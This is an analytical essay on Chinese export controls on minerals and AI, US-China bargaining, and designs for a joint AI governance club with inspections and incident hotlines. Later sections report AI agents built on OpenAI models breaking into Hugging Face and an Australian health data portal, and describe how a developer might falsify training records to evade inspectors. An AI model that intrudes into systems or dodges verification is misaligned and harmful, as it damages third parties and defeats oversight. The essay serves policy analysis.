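To get a licence to sell gallium to a German chipmaker, a Chinese refiner sends the Ministry of Commerce the contract and documents showing who will use the gallium and for what, according to *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (CSET, 2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. The German company promises not to change the use or pass the gallium on without the ministry's consent. The ministry normally has 45 working days to decide, but the limit does not apply to cases important enough to go to the State Council, China's cabinet. A single licence covers one shipment to one end user. Exporters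 with good compliance systems and regular customers can apply for a general licence, which covers repeated shipments for up to three years.

Because China's commerce ministry licenses sales by end user, it can approve a sale to a German carmaker and hold up an order from a German arms company. It keeps a watchlist of foreign buyers that don't cooperate with its checks, and a control list of buyers that Chinese exporters may supply only with special permission. A long delay can hurt a factory almost as much as a refusal, but the factory's government has no decision to object to.

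The regulations let the ministry check how foreign buyers use Chinese goods, but they bar Chinese companies from accepting a foreign government's export-control inspection without the ministry's consent. Companies that break this rule can be fined up to 3 million yuan, or about $440,000. An AI club that wanted to check how a Chinese company was using imported chips would therefore need an agreement with the Chinese government as well as the company's permission.

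China controls exports of know-how through a separate, older list under its trade law rather than through the dual-use system. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the July 2025 edition. The list bans the export of some technologies and requires permission for many more. The July revision dropped traditional Chinese building techniques, added methods for making battery materials and extracting lithium, and rewrote the entry on extracting gallium from the liquor left over in aluminium refining. China already required licences to export gallium itself, so the revised entry made it harder for other countries to set up their own production with Chinese help.

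### From gallium to seven rare earths

China began the mineral controls in July 2023, when it announced that exporters would need licences to ship gallium and germanium to any country. On 3 December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, with stricter reviews for graphite. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says observers widely saw this as retaliation for the Biden administration's latest restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment.

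China's next step was a response to tariffs rather than chip controls. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China required export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Small amounts of terbium or dysprosium help magnets work at high temperatures.

The ministry exempted electronic components and products that contain such magnets, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A foreign manufacturer waiting for a magnet licence could therefore buy a finished component from a Chinese competitor instead. Whether or not the ministry intended this, the exemption gave Chinese factories an advantage that a control with a purely military purpose would not have required.

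### The October 2025 package

On 9 October 2025 China announced a much larger set of controls, covering more rare earths, industrial diamonds, lithium batteries and the technology behind them. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the ministry said it acted because foreign companies had passed Chinese rare earths on to military users since April.

The most far-reaching part was Notice 61, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). It required a Chinese licence for certain goods made abroad, even when a foreign company sold them to a customer in a third country. The ministry had never used its export controls this way, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* (2025). The legal basis was Article 49 of the dual-use regulations (Geopolitechs, 2025). Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the terms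 resemble the American rules on foreign-made goods with American content or technology, but that the Chinese controls cover many commercial items regardless of their military use.

The rule covered foreign-made magnets, parts containing them, and sputtering targets (blocks of material that chipmakers use to coat wafers with thin films) if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value. A $5,000 replacement motor for a chipmaking machine would need a licence if it contained at least $5 worth of them. A complete machine priced at $200 million would reach the threshold only at $200,000, so the rule would probably have affected spare parts more than whole machines. Delays in getting those parts could still leave machines idle.

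The notice also told licensing officers how to treat different buyers.

| Buyer or use | Treatment under Notice 61 |
|---|---|
| Foreign military users; companies on China's control list or watchlist, and subsidiaries they own at least 50% of | Refusal in principle |
| Weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, or anything that could improve military capability | Refusal in principle |
| Logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller; memory chips with at least 256 layers; the equipment and materials for making either | Case by case |
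| Research on AI with potential military uses | Case by case |
| Medical emergencies and disaster relief | No licence, but the exporter must notify the ministry within 10 working days |

All leading AI chips are made with processes well below 14 nanometres, so the ministry would have had a say in the supply of rare earths to TSMC, ASML and the South Korean memory makers. It would not have needed to refuse anyone, because case-by-case review would have let it approve supplies to a company one month and delay them the next, depending on what that company's government was doing.

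China cannot inspect shipments in foreign ports, so it required each seller to give the next buyer a declaration stating what percentage of the item's value was controlled Chinese material. A foreign company that ignored this requirement would risk losing its next shipment from China. The American rules on foreign-made chips work in much the same way, because companies obey them to keep their access to American technology.

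A companion notice, No. 62, covered the technology for mining, refining and magnet-making. CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* reports that this notice had its own catch-all control. Together, the two notices could have limited both the supply of rare earths and other countries' ability to replace that supply.

The rule on foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December 2025 but never took effect. According to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025), Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software. He met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. NDTV Profit's *China To Suspend Rare Earth Export Controls After Trump-Xi Meeting* (2025) reports that China agreed to halt the October measures for a year. Trump dropped the threatened 100% tariff, halved the tariffs he had imposed over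 fentanyl and said China would buy soybeans again.

### What is suspended now

China suspended its October 2025 rare-earth measures but left the April licensing requirements in place, so reports that it had suspended its rare-earth controls were too broad. The ban on mineral sales to the United States is suspended separately, with a different end date.

| Control | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
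| Licences for gallium and germanium (2023) | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States; stricter graphite reviews (December 2024) | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| October 2025 package | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

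The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) gives the end date as 10 January, which is also when the wider trade truce ends. The ministry extended the other suspension on 24 November, four days before the ban would have returned. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that China had extended a pause in the measures aimed at the United States but had not eliminated its export-control regime.

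Lifting a ban does not guarantee deliveries. According to the White House's account in Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026), the Busan deal provided for general licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, covering American users and their suppliers abroad. Such licences would remove much of the delay if the ministry issued them freely, but the ministry's statement of 9 November gave little beyond the new date. Export volumes and the number of general licences in use would be much better evidence than the suspension that shipments have recovered.

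### How much leverage the minerals give

Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026), a reposted market commentary, puts China's share of rare-earth refining at 91% and of magnet production at 94%. Exame puts its share of refining capacity at about 70%. Even if the lower figure is right, other countries could not replace Chinese supplies quickly.

China's high market share indicates what it could withhold, but not how soon a foreign factory would have to stop. Each product contains only a small amount of the restricted material, yet lacking a few dollars' worth of dysprosium can hold up a machine worth thousands of times as much. Because the amounts are small, however, a buyer can afford to pay several times the usual price, and a modest stockpile may last for months. The one-year pause gave companies time to build such stocks, so a second cutoff might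 do less immediate damage than the first would have done.

The best evidence of China's leverage is what the United States gave up to have the October package suspended. China offered other things in the same deal, so the US concessions do not measure the leverage of minerals alone.

Trump said in November 2026 that the United States was producing rare earths at record levels and would catch up with China within 10 months. Freedom Bunker calls this overly optimistic and reports that China is expected to dominate the supply chain until at least 2030.

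Experience with ordinary goods also suggests a slower pace of replacement. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief, why firms may not reverse their* (2026) cites research on the trade conflict of 2018–19, in which American companies took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. It also cites McKinsey's estimate that American imports from China fell by about $130 billion in 2025 and that other suppliers replaced roughly two-thirds of this. Replacements can be more expensive. Laptops from Southeast Asia, for example, cost about 20% more per unit. Refined rare earths should be harder to replace than laptops, because someone has to build the refinery first, and China restricts the refining technology. But companies that have paid for a new supplier may keep it even after the Chinese controls end.

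### Algorithms, Manus and travel permits

China first put AI-related technology in its export-control catalogue in 2020, when the first Trump administration was threatening to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business. The addition covered algorithms, including the kind TikTok uses to recommend videos, so a sale that included the algorithm would need China's permission as well as America's.

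Manus, which built an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf), was a harder case because the company had already left China. Its founders started in Beijing but moved the core team to Singapore in mid-2025, and Meta agreed to buy the company for $2 billion that December. China's Commerce Ministry then examined whether moving the staff and technology had required an export licence, according to a Financial Times report cited in Verdict's *China reviews Meta-Manus deal over technology transfer concerns*. People familiar with the review did not expect the government to block the sale, since they did not consider the product a core technology.

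In April 2026 China's state planner ordered the companies to undo Meta's acquisition of Manus, although Meta had already connected Manus to its internal systems. Liu (2026) writes in *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus* that the authorities had reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China during the investigation. By August Manus was becoming independent again, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*. Meta said the purchase had complied with the law, but China could still force it to back out because Manus's founders and a sister company in Beijing were within its reach.

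China has also begun restricting foreign travel by people with AI expertise. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to travel abroad (The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). By September the requirement also covered some of their spouses and children, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many people the restrictions cover.

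Travel restrictions cover know-how that export controls miss, but they may also backfire. Ambitious researchers who expect to lose the freedom to travel have a reason to leave China before they become important enough to be restricted. The restrictions would also make it harder for Chinese experts to attend an AI club's joint tests or meetings about accidents, unless the government treated those trips as part of its own policy.

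### The draft controls on AI models

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue. Comments closed on 15 November, and the proposal was still a draft when Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described it on 20 November. Companies must already register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, a requirement that applies until the final catalogue takes effect.

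The draft would require a licence to export a large model's core technology, including its weights and source code, if the model took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Four exceeded the parameter threshold, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

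For now, therefore, the parameter test mostly determines which models the draft covers. It suits Chinese developers' models, which often have very many parameters but use only a fraction of them for each word. Laboratories could avoid it by building slightly smaller models, but they would struggle to plan around the ranking test, because the draft names no ranking and allows measures as different as safety and number of users.

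China would also ban exports of models trained on what it classes as "core data" and then offered as services, and require licences for those trained on "important data", its next most sensitive class. Foreigners could still use a controlled model through an app or over the internet, but running it on computers abroad would count as an export. A Chinese company that uses its own foreign data centre might get automatic approval.

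Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source releases might qualify for automatic approval. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that it wants to prevent misuse and ensure that AI "remains under human control". *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, gives a more commercial reason, which is that China now exports advanced technology as well as importing it and must stop core technologies from leaking out.

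The rules could still change what the rest of the world can download. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam (2026) notes that Indian companies running Chinese models on their own computers face uncertainty about future releases. If the final rules treat the first publication of a model's weights as an export, the ministry could block it. According to ChinaTalk, laboratories may hurry to publish large models before the rules are final.

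This could be the most useful part of the Chinese system for an AI club. Chinese licensing officers might soon be able to stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing dangerous weights, which an allied club cannot do. The draft would also ban exports of some AI systems that write malicious code and, in its biomedical section, of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous. Other frontier states also worry about these risks. Automatic approval for open models would waste this opportunity if officials granted it without testing what the models can do.

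The United States, by contrast, has dropped its own control on the weights of closed models, which used the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. If China adopts its draft, it will have a standing technical rule on exporting model weights and the United States will not.

### Deterrence, bargaining or separate markets

China and the United States now each supply something the other needs. The threat of retaliation might deter both from imposing new controls, or they might impose controls so that they can later lift them in exchange for concessions. Or each might replace the other's supplies, until the world had separate Chinese and American markets for AI technology.

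Suppose, using invented figures, that a new American chip control is worth $10 billion a year to the United States and that a Chinese cutoff of minerals would cost it $40 billion. The threat of a cutoff deters the control only if Washington thinks the chance of one is above 25%. If new refineries outside China halve the damage, that threshold rises to 50%. A cutoff would also hurt China, so China will struggle to convince anyone that it would impose one over a minor rule.

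Deterrence seems to restrain the largest measures but not the routine ones. In October 2025 the United States and China each threatened drastic measures, and both then pulled back. Smaller measures have continued on both sides. The United States kept Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell series, out of the Busan deal, and China put 10 American entities on its export control list in June 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). In November the United States restricted rented chips. Beijing had warned of countermeasures if it did so, according to a UBS analyst quoted by Freedom Bunker, but eight days after the rule came out China extended the suspension of its mineral ban.

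Bargaining explains more of China's behaviour. China imposed the December 2024 ban in response to a US chip rule, and the April 2025 licences in response to US tariffs. It announced its broadest controls three weeks before a summit, then suspended but did not repeal them. The latest extensions last only two months, so China can still threaten to restore the controls during the trade talks. But the bargaining has been mainly about tariffs and soybeans. Neither country has used its leverage to get the other to test AI models or report accidents, and the US chip controls that provoked the December 2024 ban have mostly survived.

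Some evidence also points to separation, mainly in chips and companies. By November 2025 China had told its biggest technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI chips, and Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from a peak of 95% to almost nothing. Washington's decision in January 2026 to allow some H200 sales shows that separation is reversible, at least on the American side. The Manus case and the draft catalogue point towards more separation, but China's wish to keep selling AI services abroad limits how far separation will go.

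Looking only at the United States and China understates how exposed American allies are. Notice 61 would have applied to Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies, on which an allied club would depend. China can also target one ally at a time. On 29 June 2026 it barred dual-use exports to 20 Japanese entities and forbade foreigners to pass Chinese-made items on to them, according to the text in Sinocism (2026). In July, the day after the EU sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong over Russia, China listed 14 EU entities (MOFCOM (2026)). An allied club would need shared stockpiles or a promise to compensate whichever member China targeted. Otherwise each government would have a reason to let another announce the next control.

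Both sides' leverage will shrink as substitutes appear, though forecasts suggest that neither will lose its lead before 2030. If one country ends its dependence well before the other, it will have less to fear from retaliation and less reason to trade its own controls away.

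## Whether the United States and China could run a club together

When the United States and the Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, each had thousands of nuclear warheads ready for use against the other. They could cooperate because the group restricted what other countries could buy and did not limit their own arsenals. An AI club of all holders would have to restrict its founders as well.

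### The London talks of 1975

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. In April 1975 the United States met privately in London with Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to discuss common conditions for nuclear sales. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to attend. It had helped China work towards a bomb in the 1950s, and China had since become a hostile nuclear power on its border. It also dreaded a West German bomb, and West German companies were about to sell uranium enrichment and spent fuel reprocessing plants to Brazil.

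By early 1976 the seven governments had agreed on their guidelines. A buyer's government had to accept IAEA safeguards on listed goods, protect them from theft and promise not to use them for a nuclear explosive. Suppliers would also show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. One of the hardest arguments was among Western allies rather than with the Soviet Union, because France and West Germany refused to demand safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. The group adopted that rule only in 1992.

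The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated outside the group. In August 1977 Soviet officials told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed the report, and pressure from several governments stopped the test.

Washington and Beijing have a similar motive in AI. Neither wants a terrorist group to get a model that can help design a virus, or a criminal's AI agent to attack banks in both countries. But both still think they might win in AI, whereas by 1975 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could hope to escape retaliation by building more warheads, and a 1972 agreement already limited their missile launchers. At a press conference on 20 November 2026, President Trump said the two countries could set up safeguards together, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times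 (2026). SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI.

The superpowers also sold reactors mostly to different customers, while American and Chinese AI companies compete in many of the same markets.

### Designs that need both powers

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in 2025, stays fairly close to the nuclear precedent. The United States and China would keep competing, but both would deny chips and model weights to terrorists. The threat of sabotage would restrain the two powers themselves. If one seemed about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, the other could disrupt the project with cyberattacks or, in an extreme case, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction".

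This design needs little trust, but each side has to see what the other is doing and judge when it has gone too far. A training run that is about to produce a breakthrough is much harder to recognise than a missile launch because it looks much like any other run, so a nervous government might attack too early or wait too long. The strategy suggests that the two countries explain in advance what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities and perhaps allow inspections, so although it relies on threats, it still needs some of the arrangements a club would have.

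MIRI's technical governance team goes much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered facility open to monitoring. The draft would also ban some research, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the compute limit.

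A cluster of 16 H100s running at a third of full speed would take about three years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so an unregistered cluster below the limit would be of little use for cheating. But 10²⁴ FLOP is only about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Both countries would have to stop training anything like their current best models, and MIRI's team accepts that the political will for this does not exist.

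A much smaller agreement would cover what developers must do before they release a model. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business magazine Caixin on 24 November 2026, suggests that the two governments discuss this next. They could, for example, agree on a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, and stop their laboratories from publishing the weights of any model that failed. China's draft export rules might give it the power to do this, while the United States would probably need a new law.

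Breaches of such a rule would be easy to detect, since anyone can run the test on published weights. But the members would discover a breach only once it was too late to undo, and they might never learn of weights that one of them had secretly given to a friendly government.

### What each side would have to check

The supplier regimes have no inspectors, so they are no model for checking anything else. The IAEA's full inspections are for states without nuclear weapons, whereas both founders of an AI club would already have frontier AI. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent. The two countries counted each other's missile launchers by satellite in the 1970s, and from 1988 they sent inspectors to each other's missile bases.

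An AI agreement would probably start with a count of chips. Each side would declare where its chips were, and the other would check the declaration against sales records, satellite images and electricity use. Smuggling makes this difficult. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The difference between those figures is enough chips for more than 70 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, each using 17,000 chips for 100 days. A run that broke MIRI's limit would need only about 170 chips. China would also have to ask companies to declare chips they had bought illegally, which they might do only under an amnesty.

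American sales records will become less useful as Chinese developers switch to Chinese chips. Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training the next version of its Qwen model on in-house chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. An accurate count of chips would therefore need production records from Chinese factories, and China would surely ask for the same from American suppliers.

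Inspectors who know where the chips are still need a way to check what they are computing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training, along with a record of the data and settings used in between. An inspector could then rerun some intervals at random and check that the results match the saved copies. If a developer divided a run into 1,000 intervals and falsified 50 of them to hide forbidden work, an inspector who reran 60 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified interval, using 6% of the original computing. Chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the two sides would have to agree on how much difference to tolerate.

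The reruns would expose the developer's most valuable secrets to the inspector. One way to prevent this is to do them on a sealed computer that both countries have examined and that reports only whether the results match. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on a similar device between 1996 and 2002 to let inspectors confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without learning the warhead's design. They made technical progress, but the governments never put the system into use. For AI, each side would also have to trust that the other had not tampered with the sealed computer's chips.

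Checking the security of model weights is the most awkward task, because each country's intelligence service is probably the main threat to the other's models. No American laboratory would want to show Chinese inspectors its defences against Chinese spying. Inspectors could check simpler things, such as how much data can leave a building. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 2 terabytes. If a data centre used only for training can send out no more than a gigabyte an hour, stealing the weights over its network would take about 12 weeks, though someone could still carry them out on a disk.

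All these checks cover only declared sites, so the two governments would still depend on satellites, intelligence and whistleblowers to find hidden ones.

### Whether China would let inspectors in

Chatham House, a London think tank, claims that China "cannot accept" verification that requires outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. It also argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. It therefore considers enforceable agreements politically untenable at present.

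Chatham House does not give evidence for its claim about China, and there is some evidence against it. Several leading Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, so outsiders can already examine them, though not the training process. China has also accepted intrusive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. For years it refused to let American regulators inspect the audit files of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. It agreed to inspections in Hong Kong in August 2022, when around 200 of those companies faced expulsion from American stock exchanges, and that December the American regulator said it had received full access.

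Closed model weights are more sensitive than a chemical plant or a set of accounts, so these cases don't show that China would accept inspections of its AI laboratories. They do suggest that "cannot" is too strong and that China's answer depends on what it gets in return. A sealed computer would also make much of the access that Chatham House has in mind unnecessary. The United States may be at least as hard a case, since it is difficult to imagine Washington letting Chinese inspectors into OpenAI.

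### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Talks between the two governments have not got as far as inspections. Their officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. An agreement from Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 set up a council to negotiate tariff cuts. That September the two governments held their first AI dialogue within the trade talks, at a round in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

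Putting AI under the trade talks lets senior officials discuss it at meetings they already hold regularly. But negotiators could then easily trade a safety measure for tariff cuts, and the AI dialogue could suffer if the trade truce collapses after 10 January 2027.

Later in September, Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the governments did not make clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain.

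VOA, the American government's broadcaster, asked several specialists what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments could then agree on a threshold for telling each other about incidents, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

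An attack that July shows why the companies' part matters. Hundreds of agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and says the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, an American official answering the phone on 14 July might honestly have denied any American involvement.

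### Shenzhen and after

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days later, a China Daily editorial complained that Washington was promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. The American rule on rented chips came out on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

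After the meeting, Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. He added that "we didn't get into the definition" of the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that suppressed the technology.

Bessent was more specific on 20 November, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering only major military operations, a much narrower promise. The first version would apply to a drone choosing a single target, while a general might satisfy the second by approving a whole campaign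 in advance. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it will work.

The two governments' accounts differ in several places. The September texts in the table come from ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese account of Shenzhen comes from Global Times (2026).

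| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Safety, after Shenzhen | Agreement on "minimum guardrails", undefined | Xi said the countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control |
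| Military decisions, after Shenzhen | Humans must take part | No mention |

The difference in names could matter. Specialists normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human abilities, which does not exist yet, while the White House uses it for AI in general. A future official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could claim that the system involved was not superintelligent. Unclear wording caused years of dispute over China's 1992 missile promise, even though that promise was in a letter.

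The military pledge is also weaker than the missile promises because it is harder to verify. American satellites and spies could sometimes find a missile shipment, but they would struggle to tell whether a Chinese officer had really made a decision or had just clicked to approve a machine's advice. A narrower promise with a clear subject came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

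It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th, but published accounts up to early December do not describe a session. On 4 December, China's foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News.

The G20 summit in Miami is due on 14 and 15 December (WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026)). The State Department has said that Xi will attend, but Beijing had not confirmed this by 12 November, according to La Opinión's *EE.UU. anuncia visita de Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20* (2026). Reuters expects the next Trump–Xi meeting, at the summit, to deal with tariffs, which may leave little time for AI.

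### A two-power core or a hotline

Optimists can point to the Cold War. Washington and Moscow installed their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They completed the NPT, which restricted other countries, in 1968, and agreed to the first limits on their own missiles only in 1972. A modest channel can thus come before larger agreements, though even the hotline took a crisis that frightened both governments. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that a modest result could likewise become a foundation for later cooperation on AI.

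Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, is more doubtful. He thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows, because the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Global Times quotes a Chinese economist, Cui Fan, who thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. If China shares that view, it will see little reason to freeze the competition now. China has long refused to join nuclear disarmament talks with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. It could make the same argument against a limit on training, since it has far less compute than the United States.

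Communication channels can also fail when they are most useful. Under a 1998 agreement, American and Chinese officers hold regular talks on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air. These talks stopped in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024 (UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*). An AI channel that closed for 20 months during a dispute over Taiwan would be unavailable when each side was most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

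The evidence so far fits a channel for crisis communication better than a club led by the United States and China. Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on what its laboratories may build or release. Even as a hotline, the arrangement is unfinished until the two sides agree on what to report. Joint work on testing would be a real step beyond a hotline, because laboratories in both countries could then measure the same danger in the same way. A written duty to report accidents would also be a real step if it stayed in force during diplomatic disputes.

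An accident could speed up cooperation. Governments adopted a convention on the early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, for example, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Chatham House expects durable AI governance to emerge, if at all, after a crisis makes inaction too damaging.

### What other states could ask for

The convention adopted after Chernobyl requires a government to notify any country that its accident might affect. The channel between the United States and China includes no such commitment to other countries, although VOA reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government's health data portals. Other states could reasonably ask for the same warnings the two powers give each other, along with the technical details needed to protect their own networks.

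Countries that agreed to leave frontier training to the United States and China could also ask for limits on the two powers. Under the NPT, most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. That promise had no deadline, and many other members still complain about the result. Countries making a similar deal on AI would do well to insist on something they could check, such as published test results for every model above a certain size.

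What other countries get will depend partly on what they can withhold. The Netherlands has more leverage than most because it is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, signed a joint statement with China supporting a UN role in governing military AI and continued talks on export controls, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Egyptian site Elbalad News. He also opposed an American bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, saying that the Netherlands should decide its own export controls. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed to exchange chipmaking machines for safety inspections, they would need the consent of the Dutch government, which could ask to take part in the inspections.
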